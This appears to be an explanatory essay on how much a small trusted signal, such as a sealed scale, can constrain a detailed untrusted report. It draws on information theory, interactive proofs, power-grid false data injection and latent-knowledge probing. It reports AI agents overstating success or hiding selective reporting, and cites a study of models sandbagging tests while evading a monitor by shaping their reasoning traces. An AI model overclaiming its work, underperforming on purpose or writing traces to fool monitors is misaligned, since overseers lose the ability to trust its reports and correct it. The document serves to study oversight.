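# How much a small trusted signal can constrain a detailed untrusted report

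## A detailed report checked against a small trusted reading

An overseer often has to check a long report from an untrusted source against one small observation of its own. A tax office, for instance, may compare a whole return with a single figure from an employer. The question of how much such an observation can keep the report truthful arises in information theory, theoretical computer science, and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

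Suppose an automated system runs a warehouse and files a list of the weights of its 1,048,576 crates, each a whole number of kilograms from 0 to 255. The owner cannot weigh every crate, but can read their total weight from a single sealed scale beneath them, which the system cannot tamper with.

The *state* is the full truth, here the actual weight of every crate. The *report* is the list. The *reporter* is the system, which may try to get a false list accepted, and the *overseer* is the owner, who must accept or reject the list. The *trusted signal* is the scale's reading, an observation of the state that the reporter cannot alter. In interactive proofs, where one party questions another before accepting a claim, the reporter is called the prover and the overseer the verifier. In debate, where two AI models argue for opposing answers, the overseer is the judge.

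Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, says that every proof system rests on a "distrustful attitude" towards the prover, since a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof. This distrust is a working assumption and doesn't imply that the prover is dishonest. A check that works against a reporter who would submit anything also works against a careless one.

### Bits and entropy

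*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) measures information in bits. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. N such devices can store N bits, because together they have 2ᴺ possible positions. Each crate has 256 (2⁸) possible weights, so each entry takes 8 bits and the full list takes 8,388,608 bits. The total cannot exceed 267,386,880 kilograms, a little under 2²⁸, so the scale's reading fits in 28 bits. The list is about 300,000 times as long as the reading.

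Length is only an upper limit on what a message can tell its recipient. An owner who could have predicted the reading learns nothing from it. Shannon's *entropy* measures the uncertainty that a message removes. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If the owner thinks all 256 weights are equally likely for a crate, the entropy of its weight is 8 bits. If the owner knows that the crate is equally likely to be empty or to hold exactly 200 kilograms, the entropy is 1 bit.

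For the scale, suppose the owner thinks every weight is equally likely for every crate, independently of the rest. Heavy and light crates then largely cancel out, and the total almost certainly lies within a few hundred thousand kilograms of 133,693,440. For the owner, the entropy of the reading is about 18 bits, although writing it down takes 28 bits. Entropy depends on what each party knows, so for the system, which already knows every weight, the entropy of the same reading is zero.

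### Why the question arises for AI systems

An AI system may know far more about its work than the people who judge it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a given party can observe from facts that are latent, or hidden from that party. In one example, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather. They can check its answers about temperature or wind against instruments, but they have no instrument for sunshine, so they cannot grade those answers directly. In another, a drone and its human operator receive the same camera and laser-ranging feeds, but the operator cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone may judge the shape and distance of objects much better. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training such a system to report what it believes. The usual illustration is a vault monitored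 by a camera that a thief can fool.

Agents' reports on their work are a poor substitute for observing it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 unfaithful claims, 69.3% of those it collected, as overstatements of success. One agent raised a default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding rated high or critical, but the search page still requested 100 results at a time. Counting the rows on the screen, which gives only a few bits of information, could have exposed the error.

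Omissions can mislead as much as false statements. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gain. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), agents in that evaluation launched many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluation removed the effect of the selection.

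Researchers call the broader problem of supervising such systems with limited human effort *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites progress in limited scenarios but reports no known documented case of a frontier AI lab using these oversight protocols in production.

### Three measures of constraint

A signal can "constrain" a report in at least three senses, and a check may do well on one and badly on another.

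One way to measure how much a check constrains a report is to identify which false reports pass it. Suppose the owner adds up the weights on the list and compares the sum with the scale. A list that understates one crate's weight by 10 kilograms and is otherwise true always fails, but it always passes if it also overstates another crate's weight by 10 kilograms. Because chance plays no part, the set of false lists that pass fully describes this check.

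When the overseer checks at random, another useful measure is the probability that a given false report passes. Suppose the owner ignores the scale, waits until the system has filed its list, then picks one crate at random and weighs it. A list with a single false entry passes unless the owner picks that crate, so it has a 1,048,575 in 1,048,576 chance of passing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes the same kind of check on a conference schedule that a large language model (LLM) reports as free of conflicts. If the organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, however the model answers.

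The *soundness error* of a check is the highest probability with which it accepts a false report, where the probability is over the overseer's random choices. The definition uses the highest probability because a reporter that wants to deceive can pick the false report most likely to be accepted. An average over typical reports would give no protection against such a reporter.

The scale has a soundness error of 1, the worst possible, because some false lists always pass. Weighing one random crate instead lowers the error by less than one millionth. But the scale catches every list with exactly one false entry, which the random weighing almost never does. An owner whose main worry is a single mistyped weight therefore can't use soundness error to choose between the two checks.

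How wrong an accepted report can be about the quantity that matters depends on which quantity that is. An owner who pays freight on the total weight loses nothing by accepting any list that agrees with the scale, even if most of its entries are false. But if the owner needs to know whether a forklift can carry a particular crate, the same list may give 20 kilograms for a crate that weighs 220. So the overseer has to decide what the report is for before choosing a check.

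### Accepting true reports

An owner who rejects every list will never accept a false one. This policy has zero soundness error, but it is useless because the owner ends up with no list. A check therefore also needs *completeness*, which means it must accept true reports. Goldreich treats both requirements as essential to the notion of a proof system. In the standard definition of an interactive proof, some prover strategy makes the verifier accept every true assertion with certainty. When the assertion is false, the verifier must reject with probability at least one half, whatever the prover does. Repetition quickly strengthens this weak guarantee. After ten runs with fresh random choices, the chance of accepting a false assertion in all of them is at most 1 in 1,024.

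Repeating checks doesn't reduce completeness if the verifier never makes mistakes. People do make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues build their model around this. They aim for a review that accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Each added check helps with δ but gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. Suppose a reviewer carries out each comparison correctly 99% of the time, independently, and rejects the report at the first apparent mismatch. The chance of making no mistakes in 100 comparisons is only about 37%. If each mistake makes a correct entry look wrong, the reviewer rejects nearly two-thirds of true reports.

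Imperfect instruments raise the same difficulty. The warehouse scale is exact, so a true list always agrees with it. If its reading could be off by up to 50 kilograms either way, an owner who insisted on exact agreement would reject true lists whenever the reading was off. Allowing a difference of 50 kilograms would restore completeness, but it would also let through some lists whose totals are wrong by as much as 100 kilograms.

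### Four properties of a signal

Calling a reading like the scale's "cheap but trusted" conflates four properties that can occur separately.

*Bandwidth* is the number of bits the signal delivers to the overseer. A high-definition camera above a shop's till delivers millions of bits a second. But it covers only the till, the cashier knows where it points, and the cashier can erase the footage if the recorder is unlocked in the back office. Much of the feedback that trains AI models delivers far fewer bits. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts the yield at about 1 to 2 bits per comparison.

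*Coverage* is how much of the state the signal depends on. Every electrical appliance in a house adds to the meter reading, so a few digits cover the household's whole electricity consumption. Coverage is easy to confuse with bandwidth because longer messages often describe more of the world, but the meter and the till camera show that the two can differ widely. Where householders read their own meters and phone in the figure, they know it before the supplier does and can report a different one.

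*Unpredictability* is the reporter's inability to know in advance what the signal will reveal. If a teacher draws one question by lot from a thick textbook, the class can't predict which it will be. But the question covers only one page, the answer is marked only right or wrong, and a dishonest pupil can change the result if pupils mark their own papers. Unpredictability is useful because, as Goldreich explains, a prover who can predict a verifier's questions can prepare all the answers beforehand. An owner who always weighed the first hundred crates would soon receive accurate entries for those hundred but have no assurance about the others.

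*Resistance to tampering* means that the reporter cannot change what the overseer receives. It is the only property a signal must have to count as trusted. For example, a taxpayer cannot alter the postmark on a tax return after mailing it, so the postmark counts as trusted even though it shows only a date and a place, does not depend on the figures inside, and is predictable to the taxpayer.

An AI model may control some sources of evidence about itself but not others. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) considers an evaluator who reads a model's final answer, its reasoning trace, a system log and a probe of its internal activity. The model controls one of these channels if it can make that channel show any reading it chooses while the others show their true readings. A model may control the reasoning trace it writes even when it does not control the system log.

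The warehouse scale has full coverage, since a change in any one crate moves the total, and its seal protects it from tampering. Its bandwidth is 28 bits. But its reading is completely predictable, because a system that knows every weight can work out the total before it writes its list. Weighing one crate drawn by lot gives the owner only 8 bits about one crate in 1,048,576, but the draw is unpredictable, so the system has to file the whole list without knowing which crate will be weighed.

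## What a fixed reading rules out and what it leaves open

The warehouse owner's scale always measures the total weight, and the system knows this before it writes its list. We can work out by simple counting how much such a fixed reading can guarantee.

### Cells

A signal of k bits can take at most 2ᵏ values, so grouping states by the value they produce gives at most 2ᵏ groups, called the signal's *cells*. The overseer cannot distinguish two states in the same cell using the reading alone.

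The scale can show any whole number from 0 to 267,386,880, so there are 267,386,881 cells. The warehouse has 2^8,388,608 possible states, so the average cell contains more than 2^8,388,580 of them. But cell sizes vary widely. Only one state gives a total of zero, with every crate empty. A total of 1 kilogram leaves 1,048,576 states, one for each crate that might hold the kilogram. The cells near the middle of the range are the largest.

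The reporter can pass off any state in the true cell as the truth. This follows from a principle Mahran uses throughout, that anything an observer computes from its perceptions is the same for any two situations it perceives alike. Suppose that s is the true state and s′ is another state with the same total. If s′ were true, an honest system would file the list for s′, and a check that accepts every true report would accept it. The scale shows the same number when s is true, so the owner, who sees only the list and the number, must accept the list for s′ in that case too. The owner can safely reject any list from outside the cell.

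The system therefore cannot misstate the total by even one kilogram, but it can move 50 kilograms from one crate to another in its report. It can change any number of entries, as long as the changes sum to zero and every entry stays between 0 and 255.

Entropy gives the matching limit on what the owner learns. Let S be the state and Y the reading. The state determines the reading, so the uncertainty about both together, H(S, Y), is just H(S). It also equals the uncertainty about the reading plus whatever uncertainty about the state remains on average once the reading is known, H(Y) + H(S|Y). Therefore

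H(S) − H(S|Y) = H(Y) ≤ k

On average, the reading lowers the owner's uncertainty by exactly the reading's entropy. For an owner who thinks all weights equally likely, that is about 18 bits out of 8,388,608. Some readings can reveal far more than the average. A total of zero would reveal the whole list, but this owner gives that outcome a probability of 1 in 2^8,388,608. Random weighings have the same limit on bits, but a system that cannot predict them does not know which cell its list has to stay inside.

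### The worst error within a cell

A huge cell may do no harm if the owner needs only one figure from the list, such as the weight of a particular crate. Let Q be that figure. The system can claim any value that Q takes in the true cell, so the worst error in an accepted claim is the *spread* of Q, which is its largest value in the cell minus its smallest.

The mathematical field of *optimal recovery* studies the closely related problem of estimating something from incomplete measurements while guarding against the worst case. *Optimal recovery of linear operators from information of random functions* (2024) cites older work in the field, including a survey by Rivlin and the 1980 book *A General Theory of Optimal Algorithms*. In the setup Foucart (2023) describes in *S-Procedure Relaxation*, the estimate is based on prior knowledge of an unknown object and data about it, and is judged by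 its largest error over all objects consistent with both. The target is often a single quantity computed from the object, as in *Full Recovery from Point Values* (2022), and the estimator need not recover the rest.

The smallest worst-case error that any estimate can guarantee is called the *radius of information*, a term that appears in the title of *Radius of Information for Two Intersected Centered Hyperellipsoids* (2024). For a single number, it is half the spread of possible values, because the best guess is the midpoint. If a crate could weigh anything from 0 to 255 kilograms, a guess of 127.5 is wrong by at most 127.5, while accepting the list's figure could leave the owner wrong by 255. Ignoring the list therefore gives the owner a smaller worst-case error, though it would be a poor policy with an honest system, whose list has no errors. The guarantee comes entirely from the scale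 and what the owner already knew.

For the total weight, the spread is zero. For one crate it is 255 kilograms, the same as without a scale, because the other crates' weights can offset any change in that one. The spread is smaller only when the warehouse is within 255 kilograms of being empty or full. If the scale shows 100 kilograms, for instance, no crate can weigh more than 100. Foucart distinguishes the worst error at a given reading (the *local* error) from the worst over all possible readings (the *global* error). For one crate, the local error at a reading of 100 kilograms is 100 kilograms, and the global error is 255.

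Suppose the crates stand in 1,024 aisles of 1,024 crates each. An aisle can weigh up to 261,120 kilograms, and the other 1,023 aisles together can weigh up to 267,125,760. If the total is between those two figures, the system can report any possible weight for the aisle. The owner therefore can't learn anything certain about an aisle from the scale either, unless the warehouse is nearly empty or nearly full.

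Larger groups fare better. When the total is half its maximum, the spread for a group of g crates out of n is

255 × min(g, n − g)

The reading does not constrain the weight of a group that makes up half the warehouse or less at all. For three-quarters of the crates, the spread falls from 200,540,160 kilograms to 66,846,720, and for all the crates but one it is only 255. The reading closely constrains a quantity only when that quantity is nearly the same as the total.

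Prior knowledge can shrink a cell much more than the scale does. If the owner has sealed packing records that give each crate's weight to within 10 kilograms, a list that agrees with them can be wrong about a crate by at most 20 kilograms. Constraints among the report's own claims can also narrow the possibilities, but cleverer arithmetic on the same reading usually cannot. *Near-Optimal Estimation of Linear Functionals with Log-Concave Observation Errors* (2023) cites a classical result of Smolyak that, for exact measurements, some fixed weighted sum of the readings achieves the smallest worst-case error. The result holds when the possible states form a symmetric set with no gaps or dents and the target is a weighted sum of the unknowns.

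### When the reporter controls one channel

An overseer may have several sources of evidence, or *channels*, and the reporter can set some of them to any reading it chooses. In Mahran's model, the overseer checks consistency by accepting a set of readings only if some possible situation would produce all of them.

Suppose one crate has left the warehouse. Crates A and B weigh 100 kilograms each, crate C weighs 40, and only the four events below are possible. The owner can consult the scale, a sensor on the doors and the system's log, which names the crate. The system controls only the log.

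| What happened | Change on the scale | Door sensor | Log, if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left by the north door | −100 kg | North | A |
| B left by the north door | −100 kg | North | B |
| B left by the south door | −100 kg | South | B |
| C left by the north door | −40 kg | North | C |

If A left by the north door, the system can log B instead, because all three readings would also fit B leaving by that door. It cannot log C, whose departure would have changed the scale's reading by only 40 kilograms. If B left by the south door, the system has to log B, because nothing else on the list fits a south-door exit.

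Mahran's *redundancy bound* (Proposition 23) gives the general rule. The reporter can make the overseer mistake a situation s for a different-looking situation s′ exactly when every channel outside the reporter's control reads the same in both and the channel the reporter controls reads differently.

The uncontrolled channels show their true readings for s, so any situation that fits all the readings must agree with s on those channels. Its readings can differ from those of s only on the controlled channel. Conversely, if s′ agrees with s on every uncontrolled channel and differs on the controlled one, the reporter makes its channel show the reading for s′. Everything the overseer sees then fits s′, so the overseer accepts it and draws the wrong conclusion.

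A written report is a channel that the reporter controls, and an honest report would differ for every state. When the scale is the only other channel, the redundancy bound reduces to the rule about cells, under which the system can report any list whose total matches the scale's reading without being detected.

The bound holds only if the overseer compares the channels. An owner who read only the log would believe that C had left whenever the system logged C. The reporter's actions must also not disturb the uncontrolled channels. If the system could drop 60 kilograms of ballast onto the scale as A left, the reading would fall by only 40 kilograms, and the system could log C without contradiction. The bound also depends on the owner's list of possible events. If A could also have left by the south door, the system could log A after B left that way.

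Mahran concludes that asking an AI model to explain its reasoning in the same text as its answer adds no independent channel, because the model writes both. A log that the model cannot write does add one, as does a probe of its internal activity, to the extent that the model cannot shape what the probe reads. Even a channel the model controls may be hard to falsify cleanly. The same computation produces the reasoning and the answer, so a model that alters its written reasoning to conceal something may unintentionally change its answer.

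A real model may also deceive less than the bound allows, because it has to know how a monitor will read its trace before it can write one that passes. Mahran cites an experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel in which models tried to underperform on tests without a monitor noticing. The models wrote everything the monitor read, both the reasoning and the answers, so the bound ruled out no deception. Yet when the models knew about the monitor, it approved only 16 to 36% of the attempts that lowered performance. When they did not know about it, it approved 2 to 6%.

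### When a second signal adds anything

Two signals together separate every pair of states that either one separates. A new signal therefore helps exactly when it separates some pair of states that no existing signal separates, which is Mahran's *join criterion* (Proposition 21).

A second exact scale that showed the same total in pounds would provide another 30 bits but rule out no additional reports. A count of the empty crates would help, because it distinguishes two crates of 50 kilograms from one crate of 100 kilograms and one empty crate. The number of bits still limits the benefit, since a new signal of k bits can split each existing cell into at most 2ᵏ parts.

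Mahran gives the example of a judge grading worked solutions. Each solution has a single-digit final answer and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, so there are twenty kinds. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed kind. An observer who reports only whether the reasoning is valid adds a single bit, and together the two can tell all twenty kinds apart. A longer grading guide would not let the first judge do this alone if it still covered only the final answer.

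The criterion covers only which states the overseer can distinguish. When instruments make random errors, a second identical instrument may still be worth having, because averaging the two readings reduces the error. Asking one AI judge to grade an answer several times may help for the same reason, though Mahran notes that it helps little when the judge's errors are correlated across attempts.

### Counting the undetectable falsehoods

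Suppose the state is a list x of n numbers, and the overseer has r trusted sums of them, none of which can be computed from the others. If a reporter files x + d instead of x, the report passes exactly when the errors d add zero to every trusted sum. Each sum removes one degree of freedom from d, so the undetectable errors form a space of n − r dimensions.

With a single total, the warehouse has 1,048,575 dimensions of undetectable error. The system can invent almost every entry and choose the rest to make the total correct.

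If each of the 1,024 aisles has its own sealed scale, 1,048,576 − 1,024 = 1,047,552 dimensions remain, or 1,023 per aisle. The system can no longer move 50 kilograms from one aisle to another in its report, but it can still move them between two crates in the same aisle. The worst error in an accepted aisle weight falls from 261,120 kilograms to zero. The worst error for a single crate is still 255 kilograms, unless its aisle is almost empty or almost full. Each aisle total fits in 18 bits, so the readings take 18,432 bits. To an owner who thinks all weights equally likely, they carry about 13,600 bits of information, or 0.16% of the original uncertainty. The grand total is now redundant, because the owner can add up the aisles.

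Different sums can make falsehoods more complicated without ruling out many of them. Suppose the owner adds 1,024 more readings, each giving the combined weight of the crates that stand at one position in every aisle. Both sets of readings add up to the same grand total, so only 1,023 of the new ones are independent, and 1,046,529 dimensions remain. Moving weight between two crates no longer works, and the system has to alter at least four. For example, it can move 50 kilograms from one crate to another in one aisle, then move 50 kilograms the opposite way between the same two positions in another aisle.

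Counting dimensions assumes that the unknowns can be any real numbers. Crate weights are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so in principle one weighted sum could fix them all: the first crate's weight, plus 256 times the second, plus 256² times the third, and so on. But the limit of 2ᵏ cells still applies, so that reading would have to be 8,388,608 bits long, as long as the list itself.

The same algebra determines how many meters a power grid has to protect. Controllers estimate n unknown quantities, x, from m meter readings, z, using the linear approximation z = Hx + e, where H is a known matrix and e is measurement error. They then compare the readings with those their best estimate would produce, and treat a large difference as a sign of bad data. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved that adding Hc to the readings,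 for any c, shifts the estimate by c but leaves this difference unchanged.

In the longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that such an alteration always exists when an attacker can change more than m − n meters. That leaves fewer than n trustworthy meters, too few to determine n unknowns. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) showed that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these alterations. *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* (Dán and Sandberg, 2010) gives the size of that set as n meters, whose readings must be independent.

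For example, suppose three meters measure two unknowns, x and y, and their difference, x − y. If only the meter for x − y is trustworthy, someone can add 5 to each of the other two readings, and all three will still be consistent. Any two trusted meters are enough to determine both unknowns. Untrusted meters help catch isolated faults, but they add no protection against someone who alters them together.

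### Noisy signals and patterns over many reports

These results assume exact readings. Noise reduces what the overseer learns, because some of the variation in the reading is unrelated to the state. The average reduction in uncertainty becomes H(Y) − H(Y|S), where H(Y|S) is the entropy from the noise. A noisy reading also may not place the state in exactly one cell. If the error has a firm limit, as with a scale that can be off by 50 kilograms, the overseer can allow for it by accepting a wider spread of possible states. If large errors are rare but possible, no threshold will reject every false report and accept every true one. Over many reports, though, a noisy signal can still expose a systematic falsehood.

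Economists have used night-time satellite images in this way. Governments produce the official growth figures and may want to exaggerate them, while light visible from space rises with economic activity and is hard to manipulate. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared the two. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. It used average night-time brightness for each country and year, World Bank figures for gross domestic product (GDP), and Freedom House's index of political freedom.

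Martinez estimated how much autocracies overstate their growth without knowing any country's true growth. He compared countries by the *elasticity* of GDP with respect to light, which is the percentage rise in reported GDP that goes with a 1% rise in brightness. Suppose 1% more light goes with 0.3% more real output everywhere. If autocracies inflate their growth by 35%, they will report a rise of about 0.4% for the same extra light. Martinez found that autocracies reported more growth for the same increase in light, and estimated that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. On that estimate, a true rate of 2% becomes a reported 2.7%.

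The difference could be innocent if growth in autocracies produces less light. Martinez found that it persisted after allowing for many differences between countries. An April 2018 version of the paper lists economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification among the factors examined. The difference was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. An innocent explanation would also have to account for that timing, which makes deliberate overstatement more plausible. Some unmeasured difference between regimes could still account for part of the 35%.

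None of this proves that a particular government falsified a particular figure. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, worked out how best to combine official growth figures with growth predicted from lights. For countries with poor national accounts, they gave the two roughly equal weight. If the errors in the two are independent, equal weights imply that the predictions from lights are about as unreliable as the poor official figures.

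Suppose growth predicted from lights has a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 percentage points, and a government reports 2.7% growth when the truth is 2%. The 0.7-point exaggeration is less than a quarter of the typical error. If errors are normally distributed, an honest government's figure would exceed the prediction by at least that much in about 41% of years. But over 1,000 reports with independent errors, the average gap between reported and predicted growth has a typical error of 3/√1,000, or about 0.09 points, so an average exaggeration of 0.7 points would be easy to detect.

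Even with 22 years of data from one country, the typical error in the average gap would still be 0.64 points, nearly as large as the exaggeration. Errors that recur every year don't average out. If a country's growth comes mainly from industries that emit little light, predictions from light will be too low every year, and its honest figures will look inflated. One response is to let the relation between light and GDP vary by country. Chan and colleagues did this in a study of whether democracies manipulate their growth figures, and their main finding, that over-reported growth precedes a rise in popular support, held up. Martinez's 35% is an average, so some autocracies may report honestly while others exaggerate by much more.

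## How far consistency within the report carries a trusted fact

The scale tests only the sum of the list. In most reports, some entries depend on one another, so a trusted fact about one entry may expose a falsehood in another. How much the fact can show about other entries depends on whether the overseer can trust the links between entries.

### Following one reading through the warehouse report

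Suppose the system adds to its list a subtotal for each aisle and a delivery log, which lists the crates in each delivery and their combined weight, or load. Nothing has left the warehouse. In a true report, the weights of the crates in each aisle add up to its subtotal, and the weights of the crates in each delivery add up to its load. The subtotals add up to the scale's reading, and so do the loads.

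Four crates are enough to show how these checks interact. Their true weights, in kilograms, are:

| | Monday's delivery | Tuesday's delivery | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle 1 | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Aisle 2 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Load | 140 | 150 | 290 |

The scale shows 290 kilograms, and the system reports the 100-kilogram crate as 50. If it changes only that entry, the crates in aisle 1 add up to 110 instead of the stated 160, and Monday's crates add up to 90 instead of 140. The system can lower the aisle subtotal to 110 and Monday's load to 90, but then the subtotals add up to 240, and so do the loads. It could report a total of 240 if there were no scale, but to match the scale's 290 it has to add 50 kilograms to other crates in the report.

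It can add them to Monday's other crate, reporting 90 kilograms instead of 40. Monday's load returns to its true value of 140, and aisle 2's subtotal rises to 180. The report now has four false entries, two for crates and two for aisles, and every sum agrees.

With only the list and the scale, this lie would have required two false entries. The subtotals and the log double that number, but they don't rule out any more lists of crate weights, because the system can compute matching subtotals and loads for any false list that totals 290.

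Suppose instead that the aisle managers record the subtotals and the drivers record the loads, and that the owner trusts their figures. The owner weighs the first crate and finds 100 kilograms. Aisle 1 holds 160, so its other crate weighs 60. Monday's load was 140, so its other crate weighs 40. Tuesday's load of 150 leaves 90 for the last crate. One weighing therefore determines all four weights, whereas it would determine only the first if the system had written the subtotals and loads.

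Known facts about the world can also serve as trusted links. Suppose a supplier guarantees that each delivery contains 1,024 identical crates, and a sealed tag on every crate shows its delivery number. Weighing one crate then fixes the weight entries for all 1,024 crates in its delivery, so an 8-bit reading determines 8,192 bits of the report. The tags are essential because, if only the system's log showed which crates came together, the system could assign a crate to whichever delivery matched the false weight it reported.

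A trusted fact constrains less of a report when the links between entries are looser. Suppose a machine fills crates in a known order, and each crate's weight is within 2 kilograms of the one before. Weighing one crate tells us the weight of the crate ten places later to within 20 kilograms. For a crate 128 places later, the reading no longer rules out any weight from 0 to 255 kilograms.

### Whether more detail makes a falsehood easier to catch

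A longer report gives the overseer more entries to compare, and adding an entry can't remove a contradiction that is already there. This helps against a reporter who makes mistakes. Suppose a reporter falsifies one entry and has a 1% chance of failing to adjust each entry that depends on it. The chance of leaving at least one contradiction is about 4% with four dependent entries and about 95% with 300.

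The argument fails if the reporter never makes a mistake. A program can choose a false state that fits the trusted reading and derive the whole report from it, just as an honest program derives its report from the true state. After that choice, producing the false report takes no more computation than producing an honest one, and extra detail adds no risk. The program does need to predict the reading, as the warehouse system can.

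A reporter can also leave out details that someone might check, and research suggests that human liars often do. *Verbal Lie Detection* explains that people find detailed accounts more believable, but liars worry that investigators will check the details. One solution is to give plenty of detail that nobody can verify. A meta-analysis of 14 studies found that liars gave fewer checkable details than truth-tellers, by 0.42 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random truth-teller gives more checkable details than a random liar only about 62% of the time. A separate meta-analysis of 28 comparisons, described in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, found that liars gave no more uncheckable details than truth-tellers. The amount of detail is therefore poor evidence of honesty.

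The difference in checkable details grows when interviewers ask for them. An overseer can similarly decide in advance which fields a report must contain, so that any omission is obvious.

Forgery is harder when the reporter has to alter records in several places. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes that undetectable tampering with a power grid generally requires coordinated changes to many meters, although the structure of the grid sometimes lets an attacker succeed by changing only a few. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) addresses how an operator can protect particular quantities by securing certain meters. Questioning people separately has a similar effect, because two suspects who have agreed on an alibi may still differ on a detail they never discussed.

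Forgery is easiest when one program holds all the figures and writes the whole report, as in the warehouse. Some interactive proofs use encodings that make any falsehood visible in many places, but ordinary reports lack this structure.

### One trusted label for a whole set of answers

In the most favourable case, consistency leaves only two possible reports, and a single trusted bit is enough to choose between them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such a case inside language models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), examines a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and ignores what the model writes.

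CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each. It subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the final word alone doesn't separate the two groups. It then trains a *probe*, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that the statement is true. If the probe gives p⁺ to the "Yes" statement and p⁻ to the "No" statement, training minimises the average over all questions of

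[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes the probe for assigning 0.5 to everything. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

But the pair 0.1 and 0.9 also scores 0.01. A probe that reverses every answer is just as consistent, so the score doesn't show whether a high number means "true" or "false". If the probe otherwise tracks the truth perfectly, one trusted label is enough to tell which. An overseer who knows that cats are mammals can check how the probe answers that question and then interpret all its other answers.

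Real probes make mistakes, so a single label may indicate the wrong direction. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. At that accuracy, a random label would indicate the wrong direction 28.8% of the time, and a majority vote over nine independent labels would be wrong about 8.5% of the time. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

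They also described a way to choose the direction without any label. If a probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true is false. The false side is the one where the probe puts that combined claim. This works only if the model handles the word "and" correctly.

For comparison, asking the models directly and adjusting for their bias towards one answer gave 67.2% accuracy, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when misleading text preceded the questions. In one model, UnifiedQA, the text reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations evidently contained useful information that the answers did not show.

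### Features other than truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that CCS's consistency test leaves far more than two possibilities. Any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question contains the letter k, passes the test perfectly. If p⁺ is that number and p⁻ is 1 minus it, the two add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so both terms of the formula are zero. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ perfectly consistent sets of answers, and one trusted label still leaves 2⁹⁹⁹.

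The proof shows that these probes can exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can express them all. To test what happens in practice, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. CCS's accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts stated the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a subtler test, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, and nearly half the probes still learned her view on the questions that attitude affected.

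More trusted labels can rule out some of these rivals. If Alice's opinions are random, each label has an even chance of contradicting them, so they have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten labels. A feature that agrees with the truth on 95% of questions is much harder to rule out, because it has about a 36% chance of matching the labels on 20 randomly chosen questions.

No number of labels can rule out a rival that agrees with the truth on every question the overseer can label. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two kinds of reporter from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center's report on the fooled-camera problem. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. If the judge's inferences are logically consistent and correct wherever labels exist,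 the human simulator passes the consistency test and matches the trusted labels.

Researchers have since tried to make these methods favour truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adjusted the activations so that the probe would be less likely to pick up other prominent features. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searched for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this method, without human labels, performed about as well as one trained with human supervision.

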